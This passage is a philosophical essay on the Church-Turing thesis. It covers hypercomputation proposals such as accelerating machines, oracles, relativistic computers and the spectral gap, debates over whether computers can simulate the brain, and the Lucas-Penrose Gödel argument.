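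Gandy avoided Newell's mistake by arguing from the properties of machines rather than from the agreement among definitions. But he never specified exactly what it means for a machine to calculate something, so Copeland replaced Thesis M with the sharper maximality thesis, which says that there is an effective method for every function a machine can generate. A machine generates a function if someone can set it up so that, given any input, it goes through a series of processing steps and produces the right value. A machine that generates the squaring function, for example, produces 16 when given 4. The steps don't have to be ones that a person could follow or that anyone would call calculation.

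The maximality thesis has a strong and a weak form. The strong form covers every machine that anyone can consistently describe, whether or not it could exist. It is false, because an imaginary machine that keeps doubling its speed can generate functions that are not Turing-computable. The weak form covers only machines that obey the actual laws of physics, and nobody knows whether it is true. Gandy's theorem supports the weak form only for machines that satisfy his four principles and finish in finitely many steps.

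## Whether a machine could produce what no human computer could

Hypercomputation is when a device, real or imagined, produces values of a function that is not Turing-computable. Describing such a device without contradiction is enough to refute the strong form of the maximality thesis, but only a device that the laws of physics allow would refute the weak form.

### An accelerating Turing machine

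In 1927 the mathematician Hermann Weyl proposed a machine that gets faster with every step. If the first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the first n steps take 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds. This total is always less than 2, so the machine completes infinitely many steps in two seconds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how an accelerating Turing machine could determine whether the nth Turing machine halts. It first writes 0 on one square of its tape and then imitates machine n step by step. If machine n halts, the accelerating machine returns to that square and replaces the 0 with a 1; otherwise, the 0 stays. After two seconds, the square holds the answer.

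An accelerating machine could decide halting without contradicting the proof that no Turing machine can, because an ordinary Turing machine never completes infinitely many steps. But a version of the same self-referential argument shows that no accelerating machine can determine what every accelerating machine will leave on its answer square.

The accelerating machine is still a Turing machine in one respect, since it has a finite table whose rows a clerk could follow, and Turing's definition doesn't specify how long a step takes. But if the clerk works at a constant speed and machine n never halts, she will see a 0 on the answer square forever without knowing whether it is final. The accelerating machine's extra power comes from its timing, which lets someone read the square after infinitely many steps. An effective method must give its result after finitely many steps, so the machine does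 not follow an effective method for the halting problem. Whether it "computes" the answer depends partly on how the word is used, but Copeland's maximality thesis doesn't depend on that, because it concerns only what a machine can generate.

Physics rules out the simplest kind of accelerating machine, which does each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one second, the squares are one centimetre wide and the machine moves one square at each step, it has to travel faster than light from the 36th step on. Müller cites a proposal by E. B. Davies for a machine that shrinks as it speeds up, but the proposal assumes a Newtonian universe, and a machine made of atoms could not keep shrinking.

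### Müller's dilemma

Müller thinks the description has a problem even before physics is considered, because it doesn't explain why the answer square should have any particular symbol on it after two seconds. He starts from a lamp, imagined by the philosopher James Thomson in 1954, that someone switches on and off infinitely many times in a finite period. Thomson argued that afterwards the lamp can be neither on nor off, since each time it was switched one way, it was then switched the other. Paul Benacerraf replied that there is no contradiction, because the instructions cover only the time before the end of the period and imply nothing about the lamp's state at the end.

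The accelerating machine's table likewise determines what happens at every moment before two seconds have passed, but not at two seconds itself. To get an answer from the machine, one has to add a rule, for example that a square keeps its symbol unless the machine changes it. Müller applies this rule to an accelerating machine that calculates the digits of π and writes each one over the previous one on the same square. After two seconds there must be some digit on the square. But the machine replaced every digit it wrote, and under the rule nothing else could have put one there. Müller concludes that an accelerating machine has no output without such a rule and leads to a contradiction with it.

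Müller admits that the halting machine causes no contradiction of this kind, because its answer square changes at most once, so he looks for a principle that would allow the halting machine and exclude the π machine. One candidate is that nothing can be the effect of infinitely many causes. He rejects it because he thinks a final 0 would also have to be the effect of infinitely many steps, all those in which machine n failed to halt.

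A weaker rule seems to be enough. If a symbol stops changing before the two seconds are up, and nothing acts on it afterwards, it stays as it is. This gives the halting machine an answer and implies nothing about the π machine, whose square never settles. Mathematicians treat limits the same way, since 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on has a limit and 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has none. Müller could reply that the machine has not caused the final 0, so the 0 is not an output. But the 0 is still informative, just as a smoke alarm's silence is informative because the alarm would have sounded if there had been smoke.

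Müller is right that accelerating machines need an assumption that ordinary machines don't, and that they don't carry out effective methods, but his argument doesn't show that the halting machine is contradictory. He sees little hope of proving hypercomputation impossible in every possible world, and his conclusion is about the actual one. The strong maximality thesis is therefore false, as Copeland says, but this implies nothing about what anyone could build.

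### Turing's oracle and the charged capacitor

Instead of doing infinitely many steps, a machine might get the answers from outside, as with the oracle in Turing's doctoral thesis. A machine with an oracle works like an ordinary Turing machine, except that in some states its next step depends on the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers correctly whether a given Turing machine halts, the machine can solve the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines, but not for machines with the same oracle. Turing did not explain how the oracle gets its answers. Hodges (2002), in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, compares the oracle's answers to intuition and to the decisions of the human operator of a choice machine.

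Copeland and Proudfoot suggested a physical oracle in Scientific American in April 1999. Hodges describes it as a capacitor (a component that stores electric charge) holding an exact amount of charge. The nth binary digit of this amount would be 1 if the nth Turing machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who measured the charge precisely enough could read off whether any given machine halts. In 1998, Copeland had written that research on such machines could lead to "the biggest change computing has seen since 1948".

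Hodges called the proposal ludicrous. Each further binary digit requires a measurement twice as precise, so no fixed precision is enough for all of them. If the charge is a number of electrons, the measurement gives a whole number, and whole numbers are computable. One coulomb is about 6 × 10¹⁸ electrons, a number with 63 binary digits. Those digits could encode the answers to at most 63 questions about halting, and an ordinary Turing machine can have 63 answers in its table. If the charge is supposed to vary continuously, quantum mechanics leaves it without an exact value, and Hodges compares asking for one to asking for "the exact width of a cloud".

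He also asked why a physical quantity should match the halting problem under one arbitrary numbering of Turing machines, and how anyone could verify that it did. These objections would remain even if infinitely precise measurement were possible. A quantity chosen at random would almost certainly have digits that no Turing machine can produce, but they would be useless to anyone who didn't know which questions they answered. To trust many of the 0s, people would also have to rely on a physical theory that predicted the charge, and no known theory does.

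Hodges does agree with Copeland that nobody should assume without investigation that the physical world is computable. Ord goes further in *Hypercomputation*. He thinks the failure to invent a more powerful machine is poor evidence that none is possible, and compares the situation to geometry before mathematicians took alternatives to Euclid seriously. He is right about the general claim, but the case against the capacitor depends on what physicists already know about charge and measurement, not on a failure to invent something.

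### A computer outside a black hole

Relativity offers a way for a computer to run forever while its user waits only a finite time. Two clocks that part and meet again can show different times, so a computer may run for much longer than its user waits. According to *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014), a relativistic computer relies on the structure of spacetime, not on "an intrinsic speed-up". Such a computer needs a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, in which it can run forever and a signal it sends at any stage can still reach the user by a definite moment in her life.

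General relativity predicts that a user who falls into an ideal rotating black hole that lasts forever could learn the outcome of an endless computation in a finite time. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) describes how the user could find out whether machine n halts. An ordinary computer stays outside, imitates machine n, and sends a flash of light into the black hole if machine n halts. The user falls through the outer horizon and reaches a second, inner horizon after a finite time on her own watch. By then, light from the computer's entire endless future has had time to reach her, so machine n halts only if she has seen a flash. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* reports Mark Hogarth's argument that the decision problem for first-order logic could be solved in the same way,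 with the computer going through all possible proofs and signalling if it found one for the formula in question.

No part of the device travels faster than light and nothing in it is random, but Gandy's theorem doesn't apply because the absence of a flash depends on infinitely many steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore counts relativistic computers as counterexamples to his Thesis P. István Németi and his colleagues say that their version doesn't conflict with accepted physics and that people might one day build it.

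Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent a machine from using relativistic time dilation to produce what no human computer could. They first consider empty space without a black hole, where a user who accelerates away and comes back ages less than a computer that stays behind. But quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, and the temperature rises with the acceleration. If she can survive temperatures up to T, measured in suitable units, then in a time τ on her own clock she can gain a speed-up of at most a factor of e^(πTτ). At room temperature, this allows a factor with more than fifty trillion digits in one second. The bound is very large but finite, and a finite speed-up doesn't change which functions a computer can compute.

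The black hole appears to offer an infinite factor, but it slowly evaporates by giving off radiation. Someone could prevent this by surrounding it with radiation at the same temperature. The computer would then be exposed to that radiation forever, and particles of any given energy would eventually appear. If there is any limit to what the computer can withstand, one of them will almost certainly destroy it after a finite time. Borsten and Kim also expect the user to burn up near the inner horizon, where calculations suggest that the energy of radiation can grow without limit.

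This is a strong case against relativistic hypercomputers, but it isn't a proof. Borsten and Kim rely on conjectures about quantum gravity, which has no settled theory, to exclude black holes that stop evaporating by themselves. They also assume that the user and the computer are material objects, and do not consider a user who consists only of information.

### The physical thesis

In 1985 two physicists independently proposed limits that would rule out all such devices. Stephen Wolfram, in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, started from the idea that physical laws act like algorithms, transforming a system's initial state into later ones. He claimed that universal computers can simulate any physical system. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, claimed that a universal machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical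 system". Each called his claim a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis.

Deutsch pointed out that his claim would be false if the universal machine were a Turing machine. In classical physics, a particle's position can be any real number, and there are far more real numbers than Turing machines. He therefore described a universal quantum computer instead. Copeland and Shagrir kept the Turing machine but required only approximate simulation. Their physical thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.

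The physical thesis covers more than Thesis M, because it applies to storms and stars as well as machines. Turing's arguments of 1936 do not support it, since a storm does not follow instructions or work with a limited memory. The evidence has to come from physics, and some of it is favourable. Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, reports a proof by Ning Zhong that the future state of a single quantum particle is computable from its present state and the forces on it, given a definition of computability that fits what people can measure. Randomness may be an exception. If atoms decay at truly random moments, no Turing machine can predict them, and philosophers disagree about whether this would make the thesis false. But random decays would not give anyone the values of a particular function, just as tossing a coin would not give them to a clerk.

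### A wave with an uncomputable height

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an apparent counterexample in the wave equation, which describes how sound spreads, among other things. They showed that a wave in three dimensions can start with a computable height at every point and later have an uncomputable height somewhere. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) gives a version in which the height at the centre of the space is an uncomputable number at time 2π.

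For example, if a wave starts at rest, looks the same in every direction from a centre, and travels one unit of distance per unit of time, then its height at the centre at time 1 is the initial height at distance 1 plus the initial slope there. Such an initial wave can be built from ripples, one for each Turing machine that halts. At distance 1, the ripple for machine k has height 0 and slope 1/2ᵏ. Elsewhere its height never exceeds a tiny limit, and the longer machine k takes to halt, the smaller that limit is.

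A Turing machine can calculate the initial height to any accuracy by running a limited number of machines for a limited time, since the other ripples are too small to matter. But the height at the centre at time 1 is the sum of 1/2ᵏ for every machine k that halts. In binary, the kth digit of this number is 1 exactly when machine k halts, so no Turing machine can produce it.

The uncomputable information was therefore in the slopes from the beginning, and the wave only carried it to the centre. This cannot happen in one dimension, because the formula in *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) gives the later height from the initial heights at two points and the initial velocities between them, without using the slopes.

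Weihrauch considered whether anyone could use the three-dimensional result to build a "wave computer". Preparing the initial wave exactly would take infinitely many exact adjustments. Preparing a series of waves with increasingly accurate heights doesn't help, because a ripple too low to notice can still be steep, so the later measurements need not approach the right value. They would if the slopes also became more accurate, but nobody can calculate which slopes to prepare. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it an open question whether such a wave could occur naturally, though air and water, at least, are made of atoms and so can't have arbitrarily fine ripples.

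### The spectral gap

More recent results concern the spectral gap of quantum materials, which is the difference between a material's lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Physicists call a model material gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive amount however large the sample is, and gapless if the energies just above the lowest form a continuous range in the limit of infinite size. The distinction affects how the material behaves, for example when it changes phase.

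In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can take a description of the forces between neighbouring particles in any model material on a flat grid and always tell whether the material is gapped. In 2020 Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and two colleagues extended this to chains of particles. They designed the forces so that the lowest-energy state encodes the steps of a universal Turing machine. The chain is gapless if the machine halts on a given input and gapped if it doesn't, so a general method for telling whether a chain is gapped would solve the halting problem.

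Earlier proofs that the gap is undecidable depended on conditions at the ends of the chain. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) proved that the gap of an infinite chain, which has no ends, is undecidable too. They also gave an algorithm for calculating better and better upper limits on the gap. No algorithm can do the same for lower limits, so a computer can eventually confirm that a gap is smaller than some larger number but cannot in general confirm that there is a gap at all.

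Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, showed that an arbitrarily small change to the forces makes the problem decidable for the 2020 chains. These chains divide into segments, each running its own copy of the machine. A boundary between segments adds only slightly less energy than a segment removes, and the difference shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. Any extra energy per boundary, however small, therefore outweighs this difference for all segments above a certain length. Machines that need a longer segment to halt then have no effect on the gap, and a computer can check the shorter segments in a finite time. It is unclear whether the flat grids are as sensitive to small changes.

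Undecidability also depends on the property in question. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) considers whether a single state can minimise all the local energies of a material on a flat grid at once. An algorithm can decide this, although none can decide the gap for the same class of models.

An undecidable gap doesn't refute the physical thesis. A Turing machine can calculate the gap of any finite sample of these models to any accuracy, and only the limit for ever larger samples is uncomputable. A laboratory can measure only finite samples, and a material that looks gapped at every size tested may become gapless at a larger one. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* describes such non-computability as "routine". It arises in any physics that allows someone to build a Turing machine with unlimited tape, because no algorithm can predict for every such machine whether it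 will halt, even though each of the machine's states is computable. The spectral gap results count only against a much stronger claim, that a Turing machine can calculate every physical fact about every system.

### Which thesis a hypercomputer would refute

Nobody knows whether physics allows any of the proposed hypercomputers. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) wrongly attributes the lack of a physically realisable design to the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis is about human computers, so it can't prevent a device from working. The reasons for doubting that hypercomputers are possible are physical, such as limits on measurement and the heat around a black hole.

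If engineers built a device that reliably solved the halting problem, Thesis M would be false. If the device were finite, the physical thesis would also be false, since otherwise a universal machine could simulate the device and get the same answers. If the device needed endless time and memory, as a relativistic computer does, a defender of the physical thesis could reply that it is not a finite system. A natural wave like that of Pour-El and Richards might refute the physical thesis without giving anyone a usable machine.

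None of these cases would refute the Church-Turing thesis. A clerk who looks up answers on the device is using more than pencil and paper, so she is not following an effective method. The device could lead to a refutation only if someone studied its answers and discovered rules by which a clerk could work them out by hand. Those rules would be the counterexample, whether or not someone had used the device to find them.

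## Whether the thesis shows that a machine can do what a brain does

If the Church-Turing thesis is true, a universal machine can carry out any calculation that a person can do by rote, such as a long division, a tide table or a truth-table test. The thesis does not limit what hypercomputers could do.

In this guarantee, both the human computer and the machine are idealised. The machine never breaks down and has unlimited time and tape. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so a clerk who can buy more paper could in principle continue after the computer runs out of memory, unless someone adds more.

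The guarantee covers only results, which the machine may reach by different steps, and it applies only where there is an effective method. People recognise faces without being able to write down rules for it, and the thesis does not imply that such rules exist.

The thesis also implies nothing about speed. Chess has finitely many positions, so a clerk could find the best move in every one by working backwards from the positions where the game is over. But there are more than 10⁴⁴ positions, and a machine that processed a billion of them a second would need over 10²⁷ years.

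Computer scientists make a separate claim about speed, the extended Church-Turing thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in Andrew Yao's 2003 version. In this version, if a device computes a function in time T(n) for an input of size n, a Turing machine can compute it in time T(n)ᵏ, where k is a fixed number that depends on the problem. If k is 3 and the device takes a million steps, the Turing machine may take 10¹⁸ steps. At a billion steps a second, the device would finish in a thousandth of a second, while the Turing machine could take about 32 years. Even this loose claim depends on physics, and quantum computers may refute it.

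### The missing premise

Some philosophers have drawn a much stronger conclusion from the thesis, that a computer can simulate the brain. John Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that this "follows trivially" from Church's thesis. He took that thesis to be that a digital computer can simulate anything with a "precise enough characterization as a set of steps". The entry on Turing in Samuel Guttenplan's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Mind* (1994) has a similar argument. If mathematical relationships can describe how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs, then "some specific version of a Turing machine will be able to mimic them". The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes and criticises both passages. Written out in full, the inference is:

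1. It is possible to describe exactly what the brain does, as a set of steps or by mathematical relationships.
2. If it is possible to describe a process in this way, a human computer could work out by an effective method what the process will do. **(The thesis does not supply this premise.)**
3. A Turing machine can calculate whatever a human computer can work out by an effective method.
4. Therefore, a Turing machine can simulate the brain.

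The third premise is the Church-Turing thesis. What Searle calls Church's thesis combines the second and third premises, but nothing that Church or Turing argued supports the second.

As a general claim, the second premise is false. The halting problem, for example, has an exact mathematical definition, but no effective method solves it. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, uses Turing's machine with an oracle as a counterexample to Searle. Its table is a finite list of steps, but a clerk with pencil and paper cannot carry out the step in which the oracle answers. Even if no such machine can be built, it shows that an exact description is not always an effective method. Copeland uses the name "Church-Turing fallacy" for the belief that the thesis, or a theorem of Church's or Turing's, guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the brain.

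The second premise may still be true of the brain in particular. In 1983, Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that one can assume "with some safety" that what the mind-brain does is computable. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry leaves open whether a completed neuroscience will need functions that are not effectively calculable. Newell's argument that a computer could have general intelligence relies on the same assumption as the Churchlands'. He reasoned that a universal machine, given the right instructions, can become any other system, including an intelligent one. As Copeland points out, this follows only if an intelligent system does nothing that a Turing machine cannot do.

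Even if a computer can simulate the brain, it does not follow that the mind is a computer, since a computer can also simulate a storm, and a storm is not a computer. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle accepts that a computer can simulate the brain but denies that the mind is a program. He spends the paper on a third question, whether the brain is a digital computer.

### Narrow and wide mechanism

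Mechanists believe that the mind is a machine. Copeland calls the view narrow mechanism if the machine has to be equivalent to a Turing machine, and wide mechanism if it may be one that no Turing machine can imitate. Someone who thinks the Church-Turing thesis covers all machines will see no difference between the two, and will think that anyone who denies that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine is denying that it is a mechanism. Searle complains of a similar assumption, that anyone who doesn't regard the brain as a computer must believe in an immaterial soul. If the thesis is only about human calculation, it leaves room for wide mechanism.

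Copeland describes two ways the brain might do more than an ordinary Turing machine can. It might be a Turing machine with an oracle, or it might be something other than a computer that only a machine with an oracle could simulate. He considers both to be empirical hypotheses and offers no evidence for either.

In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, the philosopher Piccinini (2007) adds a less exotic possibility, that the brain does not compute anything. A stomach is a mechanism, and biologists explain how it works without supposing that it computes. Piccinini notes that much of the most rigorous work in theoretical neuroscience likewise explains what neurons do without appealing to computation. This makes wide mechanism easier to take seriously, because the view no longer requires the brain to do something that no known device can do.

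### Piccinini's modest and bold theses

Computationalism, or the computational theory of mind, is the view that computations inside the head explain mental capacities. Piccinini finds one legitimate use of the Church-Turing thesis for this view. If neural processes compute functions in the mathematical sense, then Turing machines can compute the same functions. But the thesis gives no reason to think that neural processes do compute.

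He then considers whether a thesis about physical systems would help. His modest version is that any function a computing mechanism computes is Turing-computable. He thinks this is plausible for brains, which are small and have no access to the kind of spacetime a relativistic computer needs. But this version applies to the brain only if the brain is a computing mechanism, which is what computationalists have to establish.

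His bold version is that every function a physical system generates, by computation or otherwise, is Turing-computable. This would cover the brain without further evidence. Piccinini raises familiar difficulties with randomness and continuous quantities, but his main objection, which also applies to the physical thesis, is that the bold version covers stomachs and storms as much as brains. Computationalists want to explain what distinguishes thinking from other processes, and a property that the brain shares with the stomach cannot explain that. A true physical thesis would therefore support the claim that a computer can simulate the brain, but not the claim that the brain is a computer.

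### Independent grounds for simulation

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1996 that there is good reason to believe the laws of physics are computable, and that a computer should therefore be able to simulate human behaviour. This argument does not depend on the Church-Turing thesis, although Piccinini suspects that Chalmers also wanted to support computationalism.

Scientists already simulate nerve cells by approximating the equations that describe them. In a simple model, a cell's voltage starts at 0 and moves towards 10 at a rate equal to the remaining difference. The exact voltage after 0.3 units of time is 2.592. A computer using steps of 0.1 adds a tenth of the remaining difference each time and gets 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. With thirty steps of 0.01, it gets 2.603. Smaller steps reduce the error, and mathematicians can prove a limit on its size. The evidence for such a simulation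 comes from these proofs and the experiments that support the equation.

Equations for many interacting cells may be chaotic, so that small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubled every tenth of a second, it would be a trillion times larger after four seconds. The simulation would then no longer match the particular brain it models, though it might still behave as a brain of that kind would. Weather models similarly produce realistic weather even after they stop matching the actual weather.

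Chalmers also answers the suggestion that the brain might exploit quantities with infinitely many digits. Background noise hides differences below a certain size, so a computer that works a little more precisely than that does as well as the brain can reliably do. Copeland objects that there may be no smallest size. Even if, for each level of noise, some Turing machine could simulate the brain, there might be no effective method for finding the machine for the next level, and then no single machine could simulate it as the noise varied. This is logically possible, but it would require the brain's noise to fall at times below any given limit. At body temperature the motion of molecules always causes some noise, so one fixed level of precision should be enough.

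A simpler argument is that a brain with a limited number of distinguishable states can do only finitely many things in a lifetime, so a finite table could list them all. Copeland accepts that a Turing machine could simulate any such system by searching the table. But a table for only 100 yes-or-no inputs would have about 10³⁰ rows, and there might be no way to fill them in without consulting the brain. As with a table of 63 answers about halting, the argument proves that a suitable machine exists but doesn't show how to find it or whether the brain works like it.

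Martin Davis, in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, is more confident about the brain. He sees every reason to believe that brains execute algorithms. He admits that nobody knows whether they do anything else, but he considers it simpler to suppose that they don't. People can do long division, which is good evidence for the first claim. Simplicity is weak support for the second, because we don't need to posit any new kind of thing to suppose that some of the brain's many chemical and electrical processes contribute to thought without carrying out an algorithm.

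### A clerk with paper and a process in the head

On the human reading, Turing's machine describes a clerk who reads marks on paper and follows rules that she could state. The computational theory of mind holds that something similar happens inside her head, mostly without her knowledge. Searle reconstructs the reasoning that leads from the first idea to the second. A person can consciously do long division by an algorithm, and a computer can carry out the same algorithm without consciousness, so perhaps the brain unconsciously carries out other algorithms, for seeing or for understanding speech. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy with the clerk and does not follow from Turing's analysis of her.

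In 1980 Judson Webb tried to extend Turing's conditions to the whole mind. He argued that a person has finitely many internal states, can distinguish finitely many states of the environment, and has finitely many basic behaviours, and that her internal state and surroundings together determine what she does and remembers. Piccinini replies that the reasons for these limits apply only to calculation. Someone catching a ball, unlike a clerk doing a calculation, doesn't need to distinguish her own internal states, and the usual equations of neuroscience give neural systems more states than there are whole numbers.

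Daniel Dennett had a better argument. If a psychologist explains intelligence by supposing that there is an intelligent part in the head, that part's intelligence still needs explaining. The theory must therefore end with parts whose tasks require no intelligence, and Dennett took these to be tasks that "any fool can do". Turing's human computer, who uses no insight, can do them too, so they fall under the Church-Turing thesis. Piccinini accepts this for theories that explain behaviour by procedures. But a part can also do its job without following a procedure, as a heart valve does. A part could also need no intelligence and still do something a human computer could not, as the charged capacitor that Copeland and Proudfoot imagined would if it could exist.

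Searle objects to the theory itself, arguing that nothing is a symbol merely because of its physics. The marks on a clerk's paper are digits because people use them as digits. He writes that, under a suitable interpretation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program. He concedes that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but thinks that someone would still have to interpret the brain's states as symbols.

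The stricter definition answers more of the objection than Searle allows. A machine that adds 478 and 256 would also have added other numbers correctly, and there is no reason to think the wall would have responded correctly to other input. Neuroscientists can investigate whether the brain has processes organised like those of an adding machine, but what the states mean, if anything, is a further question.

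Searle's best-known argument against the view that the mind is a program also relies on a human computer. He imagines himself in a room, following a program by hand and producing sensible answers in Chinese without understanding a word. Copeland points out that the argument works only for programs whose every step a person can carry out, so it would not apply if the brain had an oracle. This is correct, but it does little to help most computationalists, because they think the brain's computations are Turing-computable.

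### Turing's learning machines

Turing thought that machines could be intelligent, but he did not infer this from his thesis. In 1948 he called a disciplined man a universal machine, but added that discipline "is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence" (quoted in Piccinini). People also have what he called initiative, and he wanted to find out what this is and copy it in machines. He suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine, which training could turn into something like a universal machine.

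Turing described one way to train a machine whose table starts out with gaps. When the machine reaches a combination of state and symbol that has no entry, it chooses an action at random, writes it into the table provisionally, and carries it out. A "pleasure" signal from the trainer makes all the provisional entries permanent, and a "pain" signal deletes them. Suppose the table has no entry for state c and the symbol 1, and the machine tries printing 0. If the trainer signals pain, the new entry is deleted, and the machine may print 1 next time. Turing worked through this on paper and organised such a machine into a universal one, though he was disappointed that the method was not more like teaching a child.

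In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He answered the objection that a machine cannot change its own rules by saying that learning changes only temporary rules. In his 1948 design, for example, the entries change while the procedure for changing them stays the same. He described intelligent behaviour as a slight departure from the "completely disciplined behaviour" of computation.

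A learning machine still falls within the thesis. A clerk could update its table by hand in response to the same signals, and she could use the digits of π in place of random choices, a substitution Turing mentioned. But the thesis implies only that a machine can follow a method once someone has stated it, whereas a learning machine may acquire a method that nobody was able to state, such as one for recognising faces. Experiments are needed to find out whether the training succeeds.

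The Stanford Encyclopedia counts Siri and ChatGPT among systems that carry out effective methods. If so, a clerk with enough time and paper could work out their answers by hand. This shows how much rote calculation can achieve, but it is not evidence that the brain produces answers the same way.

Turing also did not try to explain everything by computation. Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif (2024), in *Was Turing a (comp) mechanist*, point out that he considered other kinds of mechanism in other fields, and the possibility that some domains have no mechanistic explanation. In a 1951 BBC talk, he argued that a digital computer could imitate the brain, provided that the brain's behaviour could in principle be predicted by calculation. He stated this condition explicitly, whereas Searle's argument omits it. Turing acknowledged that nobody knew how to do such a calculation, and that the physicist Arthur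 Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes it impossible even in theory.

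## Whether people can calculate what machines cannot

If the Church-Turing thesis is true, a person who calculates by rote can calculate only what a Turing machine can. But mathematicians also choose axioms and think of proofs. This takes insight, which the definition of an effective method excludes, so the thesis implies nothing about how much mathematicians can establish. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose have argued, from a theorem that Gödel published in 1931, that mathematicians can establish more than any machine could.

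### What Gödel proved

The theorems of a formal system follow from its axioms by fixed rules, so a machine can print them one after another, as in Turing's argument II. Conversely, the statements that any machine prints can serve as the axioms of a formal system. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, which covers addition, multiplication and proof by induction.

Gödel gave every formula a number, which turned questions about proofs into questions about numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* gives the symbols 0, = and 1 the numbers 1, 5 and 2. These become the exponents of successive primes, so the false formula 0 = 1 has the number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5² = 12,150. A proof is a sequence of formulas and has a number too. Given two numbers, a clerk can work out by rule whether the first codes a proof of the formula that the second codes.

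For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true if and only if F does not prove G. Suppose F did prove G. Some number would then code the proof, and F could prove this by calculation. F could therefore also prove the negation of G, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. In 1936 Barkley Rosser used a slightly different sentence to show that every consistent system of this kind has a statement it can neither prove nor refute.

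This reasoning is elementary enough for F to prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which is possible only if F is inconsistent. This gives Gödel's second theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the first theorem that minds are not machines. Penrose gave a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). If it succeeds, the computational theory of mind is false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out. The argument has five steps:

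1. Suppose a machine M prints exactly those statements of arithmetic that people can establish, by insight or in any other way.
2. The statements that M prints are the theorems of a formal system F.
3. F is consistent, so it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, and M never prints G.
4. People can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. People can therefore establish something that M never prints, which contradicts the supposition.

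Lucas compared this to a game in which his opponent proposes a definite machine and he finds a truth it can't produce. If the opponent adds G to the machine's axioms, the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. The opponent might then build in an operation that adds Gödel sentences forever. But the improved machine still follows a finite rule, so it too has a Gödel sentence. Lucas was right that nobody can make a consistent machine complete by improving it in this way.

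The problem is in steps 3 and 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and M can print that conditional too. To do more than M, people have to know that F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* traces this objection to Hilary Putnam in 1960 and reports a wide consensus that arguments of this type fail.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

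People know, or have very good reason to believe, that some formal systems are consistent. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious, includes Lucas and Penrose's argument and summarises it as the claim that people can intuit the consistency of many formal systems, though no such system can prove its own. Intuiting the consistency of many systems is not enough, because a machine with stronger axioms can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and a still stronger one can prove the same of those axioms. The argument requires people to know that one particular system is consistent, the one whose theorems are everything they can establish.

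They would know this if they could tell whether any given system is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard that would be with the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. The consistency of infinitely many other systems is just as hard to determine.

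Someone who could always tell whether a formal system is consistent could solve Turing's printing problem, which is to decide whether a given Turing machine ever prints a 0. No Turing machine can do this. For any Turing machine, we can add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that the machine never prints a 0. If the machine does print one, its steps up to that point can be written out as a proof in Peano arithmetic that it does, so the new system is inconsistent. If it doesn't, the new axiom is true and the system is consistent. Koellner points out that anyone who assumes people can always tell which systems are consistent is assuming what Lucas and Penrose were trying to prove.

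Lucas replied that people may at least assert their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof inside the system but not informal arguments, and he thought that people have to assume they are consistent to think at all. This is a fair reason for mathematicians to trust their methods, but it doesn't show them that F is consistent unless they also know that F describes those methods. If F were a program of a billion lines, a mathematician might study it for years without recognising her own reasoning in it, and her confidence in herself would then give her no confidence in F. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that he might be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one.

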